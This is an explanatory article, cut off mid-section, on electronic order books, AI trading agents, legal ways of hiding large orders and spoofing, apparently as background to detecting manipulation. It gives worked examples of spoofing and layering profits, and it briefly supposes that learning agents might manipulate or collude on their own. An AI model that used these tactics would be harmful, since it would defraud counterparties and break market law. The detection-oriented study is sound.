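# Autonomous trading agents, order concealment, and the detection of market manipulation

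## How do electronic markets work, and what are trading agents?

Most trading in shares and futures now takes place on electronic venues, where computers match orders to buy with orders to sell. Traders often hide what they intend to do. A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares has good reason to hide this, because other traders would raise their prices if they knew. The law allows the fund to split its order into small pieces, or to use orders that the venue does not display. Other traders mislead the market by placing orders that they mean to cancel, usually to move the price. This practice, called spoofing, is a form of market manipulation, and exchanges, brokers and regulators run surveillance systems to detect it.

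Software places most of the orders on these venues. For a long time it followed rules that people had written. Some of it now learns to trade from experience, and since 2026 ordinary customers of a large American broker have been able to let a language model trade for them. Such programs could in principle come to manipulate the market without anyone asking them to.

### The limit order book

A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits. The limit order book is the list of these unfilled orders at each price on a trading venue. Here is a small invented one for a single share:

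| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.05 | 900 |
| Sell | $20.04 | 500 |
| Sell | $20.03 | 200 |
| Buy | $20.01 | 600 (an order for 400, then a later one for 200) |
| Buy | $20.00 | 700 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 1,000 |

The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer will pay, $20.01 in this example, and the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, $20.03. The gap between them, two cents, is the spread. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks, and the tick here is one cent. Depth is the quantity waiting at a price, so the depth at the best ask is 200 shares.

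Electronic order books process each order the instant it arrives. The better price trades first, and among orders at the same price the earlier one does, a rule that Aldridge (2026) calls price-time priority in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at whatever prices the book offers. Suppose the highest bids are two at $20.01, the earlier for 400 shares and the later for 200, and someone sends a market order to sell 500 shares. The seller gets $20.01 for all of them. The first buyer receives 400 shares, and the second receives 100 and waits for the other 100.

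If the market order were instead to buy 500 shares, the buyer would take all 200 shares on sale at $20.03 in the table and then 300 more at $20.04, paying $10,018 in all, or $20.036 a share. The best ask would then be $20.04, with 200 shares left at that price, and the spread would have widened to three cents. Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, and it is the main reason for hiding a large order.

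A cancellation changes the book without a trade. If the first buyer at $20.01 withdraws the order for 400 shares, the depth at the best bid falls from 600 to 200, and the second buyer moves to the front of the queue. The first buyer pays nothing to cancel but gives up a place in the queue, which has some value.

### Order-book imbalance

Traders, and their programs, look at the book for hints about where the price will go next. A common summary is the order-book imbalance,

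I = (B − A) / (B + A),

where B is the displayed quantity of buy orders and A the displayed quantity of sell orders. It runs from −1, when only sellers are waiting, to +1, when only buyers are. One can count the whole book or only the best prices. At the best prices in the table, I = (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5, a book that leans towards the buyers.

A lean of this kind suggests that the price will rise, partly for a mechanical reason. Suppose that market orders of 200 shares arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, and that nobody adds or cancels any other orders. A single purchase clears the best ask, but clearing the best bid first takes three sales before any purchase, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The ask therefore rises before the bid falls seven times in eight. Real books refill, and other traders act on the same numbers, so the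 real advantage is smaller than in this simplified example. A long queue of buyers is also some evidence of demand for the share, and a buyer at the back may lose patience and pay the ask.

Both reasons depend on the assumption that traders intend their displayed orders to execute. But anyone can shift I by adding an order, without buying or selling any shares, and spoofers exploit this.

### Market makers, and why honest traders cancel

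Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, traders who continually offer to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. A market maker who buys at $20.01 and sells at $20.03 makes two cents a share. Aldridge reports that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers react in tiny fractions of a second, had taken over this business on most venues. Aldridge also reports that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads.

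The market maker takes a risk to earn the two cents, because some of the people it trades with know more than it does. They buy just before the price rises and sell just before it falls. In the model that Glosten and Milgrom published in 1985, the spread compensates the market maker for losses to these traders. In Kyle's model of the same year, an informed trader conceals orders among those of uninformed traders, and the market maker sees only the total flow and sets the price from it. Order flow carries information in both models, so a market maker has to keep revising its prices.

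Speed makes this worse because public news that changes the value of a share puts every waiting quote out of date at once, and the first trader to reach the exchange can trade at the old prices with anyone who has not updated their quotes. Budish and colleagues (2015), whose argument Aldridge sets out, compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm must pay for speed to avoid falling behind, but none is ahead once they all have. Aquilina and colleagues (2022) found frequent races to trade on out-of-date quotes in London Stock Exchange records that include failed orders, which ordinary trade data leave out. These races lasted microseconds and made up a substantial share of trading volume.

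An honest market maker therefore cancels orders all day. If a firm keeps one buy order and one sell order in the book, it replaces both whenever its estimate of the share's value changes. If the estimate changes twenty times before anybody trades with it, the firm has cancelled forty orders for one trade, though it was willing to trade on any of them while they stood. Other honest traders cancel, for example, because they offered to buy on two venues and got their shares on the first, or because the price moved away and they have to place new orders closer to it. A high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of spoofing, so a surveillance system that raised an alert on every cancelled order would produce far more alerts than its staff could handle.

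Displayed depth can also disappear quickly. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. High-frequency firms amplified the fall as waiting orders disappeared, though they did not start it.

### Three kinds of trading agent

A trading agent is software that decides on its own which orders to place and cancel. The oldest kind follows fixed rules. For example, an agent might buy 100 shares every minute until it holds 10,000. A market maker's agent might post a bid and an ask around an estimate of fair value and move both when the estimate changes. The rules can be very elaborate, but a person wrote them, and another person can read them later to learn the program's purpose.

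Agents of the second kind learn by reinforcement learning. The designer gives the program a number to maximise as its goal, and training produces the behaviour. The result is usually a large table or a neural network, which may contain no line that anyone could identify as the strategy.

The third kind is built on a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design as a loop. The agent takes in prices, news or charts and retrieves its records of earlier decisions. It then reasons about what to do, sends orders, and uses the outcome in the next round. An older prediction model in finance would only pass a forecast to another system.

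The research on this third kind is large but uneven. Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies up to the end of September 2026, and 80 of them tested an agent's own trading decisions under market conditions, whether in historical data, a simulation or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit trading costs, and 50 reported keeping the test period separate in time from the data used to build the system. A strategy that trades often can look profitable if the spread isn't subtracted, so the profits in papers that don't report trading costs deserve some suspicion.

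Firms can combine all three, in an arrangement described by an article in the trade publication A-Team Insight. Fast engines with fixed rules execute orders and make markets, because those are the tasks where a firm most needs to predict and explain what its software will do. Reinforcement learning adjusts the engines' settings, timing and choice of venue within set limits. A language model helps people configure and supervise the whole system. This division of labour makes sense because a language model cannot write out an answer in the microseconds that a race for a stale quote lasts.

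### Reinforcement learning and artificial markets

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes a state (for example, the imbalance, the spread and how many shares it holds), takes an action (place an order, cancel one, wait) and receives a reward r, such as the change in its profit. It tries to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of that sum for each action a in each state s. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state s′. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at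 random in case it is better. An action that makes no profit by itself can still have a high estimate if it tends to lead to a state in which profit is easy. The formula does not distinguish lawful from unlawful profit, so a designer who wants that distinction has to build it into the reward or forbid some of the actions.

Trial and error with real money is expensive, and testing manipulation on a real market is illegal, so researchers do much of this work in agent-based simulations, artificial markets in which many programmed or learning traders interact. The researcher writes the matching rules, fills the market with traders of various types, runs it many times, then changes one thing and runs it again. Gode and Sunder (1993), whose work Aldridge recounts, used "zero-intelligence" traders that bid at random. These traders captured nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as humans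 did, but only when a budget rule prevented them from making trades at a loss. Most of that gain came from the market's rules. Simulation is also useful for studying manipulation because the researcher knows what each program was built or rewarded to do, which nobody knows about the traders behind real market data. The drawback is that the other traders are invented, and if they respond too readily to imbalances between buy and sell orders, spoofing will be more profitable in the simulation than on an exchange.

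### How far agents are in use at the end of 2026

Professional firms use AI widely but give it little freedom to trade. Mercer, a consultancy, surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reported that 55% used AI in the investment process of at least one strategy and another 27% were running pilots, but that the industry had stopped well short of giving AI real autonomy. Firms most often used it to automate work and assist staff. In November, Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported a similar pattern among capital-markets firms, nearly half of which had generative AI in production.

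Some systems go further. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, cites AlphaGPT, which generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data without a person at each step. The hedge-fund company Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed the system. AlphaGPT's autonomy is in research, the stage before any order reaches a market. Large American banks have begun using agents in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026).

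It is harder to tell how widely reinforcement learning is used in trading. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), respondents reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of reinforcement learning, perhaps because firms can buy language models ready-made. But the survey covers financial services in general, so it counts a bank's customer-service assistant as well as a trading desk's systems.

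Many professional traders think that fully agentic trading is still far off. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reported this view on 20 November 2026 and gave two reasons for it, the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people. Participants at an industry meeting covered in WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* agreed that fully autonomous behaviour was "nowhere near production-ready". Eden Simmer, head of equity trading at the bond and fund manager Pimco, gave a more practical reason in The Trade's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*. She said that when markets turn violent, traders first shut the machine off and go to a person.

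Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, and some of their bosses are less sure. *AI could shrink trader roles* reports that DekaBank and BNP Paribas Asset Management named hedging and bond trading among the areas ready for automation. One manager in the report wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. The manager was asking about the near future, though, and would still have two people watching the agents.

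Retail brokers have moved faster. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate account, where the agent can place orders without the customer's input on each one. The agent can spend only the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Robinhood's terms state that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". At the end of September it began offering ready-made agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. These agents take instructions in plain English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example of a standing order to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. At the time, the brokers eToro and Public and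 the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect outside agents but had no comparable product of their own.

It is unclear how closely customers watch these agents. Roberts says users can switch on approval for each trade, whereas 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says it is on by default.

The number of agent accounts is growing quickly from a small base. Customers had opened more than 70,000 by early July and more than 150,000 by late September. Roberts also reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, which is hard to believe if they are all small investors' trades. 卜 calls them operations, which could include every price check. The assets in these accounts are a better guide to the scale of agent trading. On the October earnings call, carried in Chinese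 by 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Robinhood put them at over $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform, or roughly 0.06%. Many of the early users were experimenting. Mazzilli, writing for The Information in July, found customers who ran agents against each other or against themselves, and some who used the accounts mainly for research.

Robinhood earns much of its revenue by sending customers' orders to market makers, trading firms that pay for the orders because they expect to profit from the spread. Small investors' orders suit these firms because such orders seldom signal a wider move in the price. Mazzilli points out that an agent's orders could be less profitable for market makers if it trades quickly on news, or more profitable if its strategy is easy to anticipate.

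## How do traders hide large orders?

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares, but the order book has only a few hundred for sale at the best price. If the fund announces its order, it could end up paying more, because sellers could cancel their offers and ask for a higher price, and other traders could buy shares first, hoping to sell them to the fund at a profit.

Even one ordinary order gives other traders a weak clue about where the price is heading. Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2027), in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, trained a neural network to forecast short-term price moves in seven Nasdaq shares from the stream of orders, cancellations and trades. They then added invented events to the record and measured how the forecast changed. When they averaged over many events, the forecast moved in the same direction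 as real prices had after similar events in 97.2% of cases, excluding kinds of event with a negligible effect. The network's individual forecasts of whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same were right a little under half the time, compared with a third for guessing. An order for 100,000 shares, or a series of small orders all to buy or all to sell, is a much stronger clue.

Large traders usually start by splitting the full quantity they want to trade, called the parent order, into small orders called child orders.

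### Hiding among uninformed traders

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much a trader with a secret can gain by hiding among uninformed ones. The model has an insider who knows what a share will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who see only the total of everybody's orders. The market makers set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total, so on average they break even. If the insider buys x shares and the noise traders buy u (a negative number when they sell), the price is

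p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where p₀ is the price before trading and λ is the price impact of each share. In the version with a single round of trading, λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ. Here σᵥ is the market makers' uncertainty about the share's value, and σᵤ is the amount by which the noise traders' total typically varies.

Suppose the share price is $20, σᵥ is $1 and σᵤ is 10,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per hundred shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth $21 maximizes expected profit by buying 10,000 shares, which raises the price to $20.50 on average and yields $5,000. Buying 20,000 would push the price to $21 and leave no profit. With twice as much noise trading, the insider could buy twice as many shares at the same average price and earn twice as much. Kyle calls the noise trading "camouflage", and the insider's profit comes from the noise traders' losses.

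With many rounds of trading, the insider also has to decide when to buy. Each purchase raises the price of all later ones, so the insider spreads the purchases out, and the price reflects the insider's information gradually. When trading is continuous, the information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reaches the share's true value only at the end of trading.

A pension fund investing its members' contributions usually has no inside information, but market makers cannot tell its orders from an insider's, so they raise the price for both.

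### Trading fast or slowly

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) considers a trader without inside information who has to sell a block of shares by a deadline. It divides price impact into a permanent part, which lasts at least until the trader has finished selling, and a temporary part, which disappears before the trader sells the next slice of the block. Selling quickly costs more in temporary impact, but selling slowly gives the price more time in which it may move before the trader has finished.

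Take the simplest case, where all the impact is temporary and grows in proportion to the size of the slice. Selling 100,000 shares at once lowers the price received by 10 cents a share and costs $10,000. Ten slices of 10,000 shares lower it by one cent each, so the whole sale costs $1,000. The price may drift meanwhile. If it moves at random between slices, with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the seller is exposed on 90,000 shares during the first gap, 80,000 during the second and so on. The standard deviation of the proceeds is then

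$0.05 × √(90,000² + 80,000² + … + 10,000²) ≈ $8,400.

| Schedule | Cost of impact | Typical gain or loss from price moves |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | $10,000 | none |
| Ten equal slices | $1,000 | $8,400 |
| Ten shrinking slices (19,000 shares, then 17,000, down to 1,000) | $1,330 | $6,200 |

Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimizes E + aV, where E is the expected cost, V is its variance, and a measures how much the trader dislikes risk. A trader who is indifferent to risk sells in equal slices. A risk-averse trader should sell faster at the start. Starting from equal slices, moving some of the selling earlier lowers the variance in proportion to the amount moved but raises the expected cost only in proportion to its square, so a small shift adds very little cost. Huberman and Stanzl's *Optimal Liquidity Trading* also finds that risk-averse traders should make their orders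 smaller over time.

These schedules can be fixed before trading starts because, in the basic model, prices follow a random walk, so nothing that happens during trading helps predict the next price move. Almgren and Chriss also calculated how much a trader could gain by exploiting price trends. The gain was small and did not grow with order size, so it hardly matters for a very large order.

### The square-root law

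Kyle's price rule is linear, and so is the impact in the example above. Measured impact grows more slowly than the order does. According to the square-root law, a parent order of Q shares moves the price on average by

I = c σ √(Q / V),

where V is the number of shares traded that day, σ is the daily volatility (roughly, how far the price moves in a day), and c is a constant close to 1.

*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tested this on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with the private records of particular hedge funds. Sato and Kanazawa had every order in every liquid share from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow each trading account. They measured the exponent separately for 2,299 cases, each a share in one of two periods, and the average was 0.489. The same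 method also returned 0.489 on artificial prices that followed an exact square root, so the shortfall from one half is a bias of the method, and the corrected average is 0.500. The scatter between shares was about what chance alone would produce. They repeated the test for 1,293 active traders and got a similar average, with more scatter.

The average value of c in the Tokyo shares was 0.842. Suppose a $20 share has a daily volatility of 2%, and 10 million shares change hands in a day. An order for 100,000 shares is 1% of that volume, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the expected impact is 0.842 × 2% × 0.1, which is about 0.17%, or 3.4 cents. An order four times as large would move the price by 6.7 cents, whereas a linear rule would give 13.5 cents.

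Sato and Kanazawa studied only one exchange, and they had to infer the parent orders by treating each unbroken run of purchases or sales from one account as a single order. Still, this is by far the most complete test of the law to date, and it ruled out two well-known theories in which the exponent should vary from share to share with the sizes of parent orders.

The law also suggests that the ten-slice example overstates what slicing saves. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, note that average impact depends very little on the number of slices or the time taken, provided the trader isn't too large a part of the market. Traders still have a good reason to split large orders. In the most liquid Tokyo shares, the quantity waiting at the best price is typically about one ten-thousandth of the day's volume, so an order for 1% of the day's volume is a hundred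 times larger and would climb far up the book if it arrived all at once. Once the slices are small enough for the book to absorb, though, cutting them finer or waiting longer seems to save little on average.

Maitrier and colleagues used the same exchange's records to study why trades move prices. In Kyle's model, prices move because an order may come from someone with private information. The researchers shuffled the traders' identities at random, assembled artificial parent orders from unrelated trades, and found that these followed the same square-root law as the real ones. They concluded that impact is essentially mechanical, a response to the trades themselves. This doesn't fully refute Kyle's model, in which market makers also respond to all orders alike because they can't see who sent them. But it does limit what concealment can achieve, since even a perfectly disguised order moves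 the price. Every order in the Tokyo data was anonymous to other traders, so the square-root law describes the cost of a large order that its owner has already tried to hide. Being recognised adds a further cost, which can't be measured from these data.

### How the slices go out

The simplest schedule is time-weighted. To buy 100,000 shares between 10:00 and 15:00, a program buys 20,000 an hour in equal slices. A volume-weighted schedule instead follows the usual pattern of trading. If a fifth of the day's shares normally change hands in the first hour, the program buys a fifth of its order then, when its trades are hardest to distinguish from other people's. Its target is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total money spent on the share that day divided by the number of shares traded. If 2,000 shares trade at $20 and 1,000 at $20.30, the VWAP is $20.10.

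Clients like the VWAP because they can easily check a broker's price against it. But a very large buy order, such as one that makes up half the day's trading, raises the average along with the price the buyer pays, so the purchase looks cheaper than it was.

A program that buys exactly 1,000 shares at the start of every minute is easy to spot. Execution programs therefore randomly vary the size of their orders and the time between them. This sometimes puts a program ahead of or behind schedule, which slightly increases the risk that Almgren and Chriss describe.

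In the Tokyo records, Maitrier and colleagues found that most parent orders were between 0.1% and 1% of the day's volume, and that traders typically split them into about ten child orders. The average wait between child orders rose from 25 seconds for the smallest parent orders to about 150 seconds for those at 1% of the day's volume. The researchers suggest that traders with larger orders wait longer to avoid detection by market makers. A parent order of 10% of the day's volume took about 90 minutes. On average, traders kept a steady pace, perhaps a little faster at the start and the end.

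Reinforcement learning can replace the fixed schedule. The agent's state includes the time left, the shares left, the spread and the order-book imbalance. It chooses how much to trade and whether to pay the spread now or wait with a limit order. Its reward is usually the negative of the implementation shortfall, which for a seller is the value of the shares when the order began minus the money received. If 100,000 shares at $20 bring in $1,997,500, the shortfall is $2,500. If prices followed a random walk, the agent would have little to learn beyond the Almgren-Chriss schedule, so its advantage has to come from things that model leaves out, such as imbalance. For example, a seller can wait when the book shows more demand to buy than to sell.

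Training such an agent is difficult because historical records only show what other traders did without the agent's orders in the book. The agent therefore has to learn either in a simulated market or with an assumed formula for its own impact. Linna and colleagues built their method partly to address this lack of data. Separately, several such agents selling in the same market might learn to collude.

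### Icebergs, hidden orders and dark pools

Splitting hides the size of the parent order, but every child order waiting in the book is still visible. Exchanges also openly let traders hide the orders themselves. This is legal because the trader intends to buy or sell the hidden quantity.

An iceberg order displays a small part of its size and refills that part as it trades. Suppose a buyer wants 5,000 shares at $20.01 but displays only 200, and another buyer displays 400 at the same price. The order book shows 600 shares wanted at $20.01, but a market order to sell 1,000 would fill entirely at that price, because the last 400 would trade with the hidden part of the iceberg. Hiding the size makes the iceberg order slower to fill, because on most exchanges displayed orders trade before hidden ones at the same price, and each refill joins the back of the queue.

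A fully hidden order displays nothing. Traders often place one at the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If those are $20.01 and $20.03, a trade at $20.02 gives the buyer and the seller each a price one cent better than the displayed one. *Hide-and-Seek*, by the exchange operator Cboe, reported that the share of hidden orders that traded at the midpoint on Cboe's American exchanges rose from about 40% to more than 50% by October 2022.

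Dark pools are private trading venues that display no orders, so other traders learn of a trade only after it has happened. Many dark pools match buyers and sellers at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the exchanges, which means they use those prices without helping to set them. The risk for the user is that an order may find no match. A fund that waits an hour without a trade may have to go back to the exchange after the price has moved.

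Some hidden orders limit who can trade against them. In April 2026, one of Cboe's exchanges introduced a hidden order that trades only with small investors, according to the April issue of Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). It lets market makers offer a slightly better price without the risk of selling to an informed trader. By July, five firms were using it every day.

### How much trading is out of sight

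On the three largest American exchange groups, trades with hidden orders rose from 12–14% of volume at the start of 2017 to 16–19% by the third quarter of 2022. Cboe's *Hide-and-Seek* took these figures from data published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. According to the SEC's *MIDAS Feedback*, the data exclude trading away from the exchanges, the opening and closing auctions, and any exchange that doesn't publish enough to show which trades involved a hidden order.

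Trading away from the exchanges is larger. It reached a record 50.61% of American share volume in 2025, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, and was 50.1% in July 2026, according to that month's issue of Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter*. Most of this volume has little to do with hiding large orders. Dark pools, including platforms run by a single dealer, accounted for 17.74% of all volume in 2025, and much of the other off-exchange volume was small investors' orders that brokers had sent to market makers. If a little under a fifth of exchange trading still involves hidden orders, roughly a quarter of all American share trading is against orders that nobody displayed. This estimate combines figures from different years, so it is only a rough guide.

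Dark pools originally appealed to investors who wanted to trade a large block all at once. Rosenblatt found that pools specialising in blocks were among the worst performers of 2025, and that the market share of block trades in private pools had fallen to new lows. Dark pools now seem to handle mostly small orders, many of them presumably slices of larger orders that investors are both splitting and hiding.

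The share of trading in Britain's 350 largest listed companies that goes through public limit order books fell from around 40% of the value traded in 2019 to about 25% in early 2026, according to *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), from Britain's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The latest figure for British shares is 27%, for October 2026 (Jakubowski 2026, in *FCA*). Here too, only some of the trading outside the order books is hidden. A good deal of it moved to the closing auctions, which are public, and much of the rest is traded directly between an investment firm and its client.

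Futures traders also use dark pools. Dark pools' share of trading in Nikkei 225 mini futures, a popular contract on the Japanese stock index, peaked at 13.2% in August 2025 and was about 11% a year later (Bulusu, 2026, *Nikkei 225 mini derivatives see growth in dark pool trading activity*).

### Finding the hidden order

Splitting leaves its own trace in the sequence of market order signs, where each buy counts as +1 and each sell as −1. If traders acted independently and sent one order each, the signs would look like coin tosses. In real markets, a purchase makes further purchases more likely, and this effect fades extremely slowly, a pattern researchers call long memory. The correlation between the signs of two orders τ places apart falls roughly as τ^−γ, with γ near 0.5. At a distance of 100 orders, it is still about a tenth of what it was between neighbours, and at 10,000 it is about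 a hundredth.

Lillo, Mike and Farmer (2005), in *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand*, traced it to order splitting. Suppose that the number of parent orders with L child orders is proportional to L^−(α+1), so that very long ones are rare but not negligible. Pick a child order at random and look τ places further on. The second order can come from the same parent only if that parent has more than τ children. Adding up the chances over all such parents gives a correlation that falls off as τ^−(α−1), so the theory predicts

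γ = α − 1.

A measured γ of 0.5 therefore requires α to be 1.5 (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand*, 2008). Lillo, Mike and Farmer lacked the data for a proper test because hardly any public records linked child orders to their parents. Sato and Kanazawa later had such records for Tokyo, and their paper *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory* (2023) gave the theory its first solid quantitative support.

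Other explanations were possible, such as traders copying one another or reacting to the same news. *Why is order flow so persistent?* (2011) recounts a test by Gerig on one London share, which found long memory among orders from the same brokerage but not among orders from different brokerages. That pattern is consistent with splitting rather than copying. *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) describes a statistical objection raised by Axioglou and Skouras. If buyers dominate on Monday and sellers on Tuesday, a series that joins the two days can appear to have long memory even though neither day does. This may well account for part of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the memory follows the lengths of parent orders in the Tokyo records.

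Long memory lets other traders infer that somebody is probably in the middle of a large order, but not who it is or how much is left. They also can't predict the price nearly as well as the orders, because market makers expect the next purchase too and adjust. Maitrier and colleagues observed this adjustment in traders with waiting orders, who tended to raise their price after a sale.

Icebergs are easier to find individually. If a trade removes 200 shares from the best bid, another 200 immediately appear at the same price, and this repeats several times, an observer can be fairly sure there is an iceberg. A single trade can also be enough, because if the book displays 600 shares at $20.01 and 1,000 trade there, 400 were hidden. The observer can then use the sizes of earlier icebergs to estimate how much is left. A program can do the same with a statistical model trained on past refills,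 but it will sometimes be wrong because market makers also replace their orders quickly.

A fully hidden order leaves no refills to count, so some traders probe for it by sending a very small order at a price where the book displays nothing. If the small order trades, a hidden order was there. Each probe costs little, and several quick fills suggest that the hidden order is large. Traders can probe dark pools the same way, but many pools let users set a minimum trade size so that an order for 100 shares can't reveal one for 50,000.

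A trader who has detected a parent order can trade ahead of it. Suppose the pension fund has bought 20,000 of its 100,000 shares and another firm guesses that more purchases are coming. The firm buys 5,000 shares at $20.03 and offers them at $20.06. If the guess is right, the firm earns $150 and the fund pays $150 more. If the fund has already finished, the firm is left with shares whose price is likely to fall back as the impact of the earlier purchases fades. The firm can make this guess from public data, whereas a broker who trades ahead of its own client's order abuses information that the client gave it in confidence.

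### Does concealment harm other traders?

When the pension fund hides its order well, the money it saves comes mainly from traders who would have raised their prices or bought ahead of it. Few people would want to protect that income. Concealment is harder to justify for the informed trader in Kyle's model, who profits at the expense of everyone trading for other reasons. But that trader's orders also make the price reflect what the trader knows. If informed traders had to announce every order, the price would jump before they could profit, and fewer people would spend money on finding out what shares are worth.

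Concealment may also affect people who never deal with a hidden order. Dark pools copy their prices from the public order book. If uninformed investors move to dark pools, the orders left on the exchange are riskier to trade against, so market makers there widen their spreads. This also worsens the prices that dark pools copy. Some responses to an earlier FCA consultation partly support this. Several respondents called the public book "toxic", meaning that faster traders pick off the orders waiting there. But some also thought that informed orders were now going to private dealers first, which would leave less information on the exchange.

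It is unclear from British data whether trading away from the public order book harms the market. Spreads on the public book have widened as its share of trading has fallen. But they have also widened in other European markets, where the public book has a larger but also falling share, and prices have been more volatile. The quantity waiting near the best prices has stayed steady or grown. In periods of stress, such as the start of the pandemic in 2020, trading on the public book increased. The FCA concluded that there was no case for restricting trading elsewhere, and it is proposing to let exchanges place hidden midpoint orders in the same book as displayed ones. It also acknowledged that its figures don't establish cause and effect, and that there is less research on private dealing than on dark pools. One respondent pointed to the FCA's own earlier research, which suggested that dark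 trading may harm the market once its share is large enough.

A recent simulation by Aldridge is more favourable to secrecy. It modelled a displayed exchange, a dark pool and a periodic auction as three versions of one queue. Traders in the dark pool were 17% better off in total than those on the exchange, who were 52% better off than those in the auction. Traders who can't see the queue have less reason to give up and leave it. But the result comes from one set of assumed values for how often traders arrive and how much they mind waiting, and a model of waiting can't show what would happen to prices if most orders were dark.

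At present levels, hiding large orders appears to do little harm to the market as a whole, and it saves money for the funds that do it. The main uncertainty is how far the public order book could shrink before its prices became unreliable. The FCA doubts that any single number could mark that point, and plans to watch spreads, depth and volatility together.

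## How does spoofing work, and when does it pay?

Spoofing adds fake demand to the displayed order book, whereas hiding an order keeps real demand out of it. A spoofer usually wants to move the price slightly and briefly while trading in the opposite direction.

### A spoof from start to finish

Suppose a share has a best bid of $20.01 and a best ask of $20.03, with 200 lots of 100 shares waiting at each price. The order-book imbalance is (200 − 200) / (200 + 200) = 0. Twenty of the lots on sale at $20.03 belong to a trader who wants to sell quickly but would rather get $20.03 a share than the $20.01 a market order would bring.

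The trader now places a buy order for 300 lots at $20.01, intending to cancel it. The imbalance becomes

I = (500 − 200) / (500 + 200) = 0.43.

Other traders' programs detect the change and update their forecasts. If they estimate the probability that the next price move will be upward as (1 + I)/2, their estimate rises from 50% to 71%. Some buyers who had been waiting at $20.01 decide to pay $20.03 before the price goes up. Some sellers withdraw their offers, hoping for a higher price. The trader soon sells the 20 lots and cancels the order for 300.

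The spoofer has sold 2,000 shares at $20.03 each instead of $20.01, a gain of $40. If the ask had risen by a cent before the sale, the gain would have been $60.

The spoofer's profit comes from the buyers who paid the ask. They gave up two cents a share to avoid a price rise that was no more likely than a fall. A market maker can also lose if it raises its bid because of the false imbalance, buys at the higher price, and the price then falls back. Honest sellers also gain, because the spoof helps them sell at a good price.

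The spoofer's main trading risk is that somebody sells into the false order. Earlier orders trade first, so the 200 lots ahead of the false order give it some protection. But a market order to sell 250 lots would fill those 200 and 50 of the spoofer's, leaving the spoofer with 5,000 unwanted shares. Selling them at the next bid down, $20.00, would lose $50, which is more than the spoof would have earned. Spoofing therefore pays only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss from accidental purchases plus the expected penalty for getting caught.

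### Layering and related tactics

Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive prices. Instead of 300 lots at $20.01, the spoofer might place 100 lots at each of the three prices below it. These orders don't change the imbalance at the best prices, but a count of the whole book still includes the extra 300 lots, and the false orders are less likely to trade. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) also describes "vacuuming", in which large orders absorb the trading interest at certain prices, and cancelling them leaves a gap through which the price can jump.

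A spoofer can also place the false order in one market and trade in another. If two shares usually move together, a false sell order in one may lower the price of the other.

Quote stuffing means flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations, typically to slow down other traders' systems. It can work even if nobody thinks the orders are genuine. In momentum ignition, a trader starts a price move with a burst of aggressive orders, many of which trade, and hopes others will join in. The trader then sells to them at the higher price, or buys from them at the lower one. Because the opening trades are real, the trader may not have the intent to cancel that defines spoofing.

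### Weighing the gain against the fine

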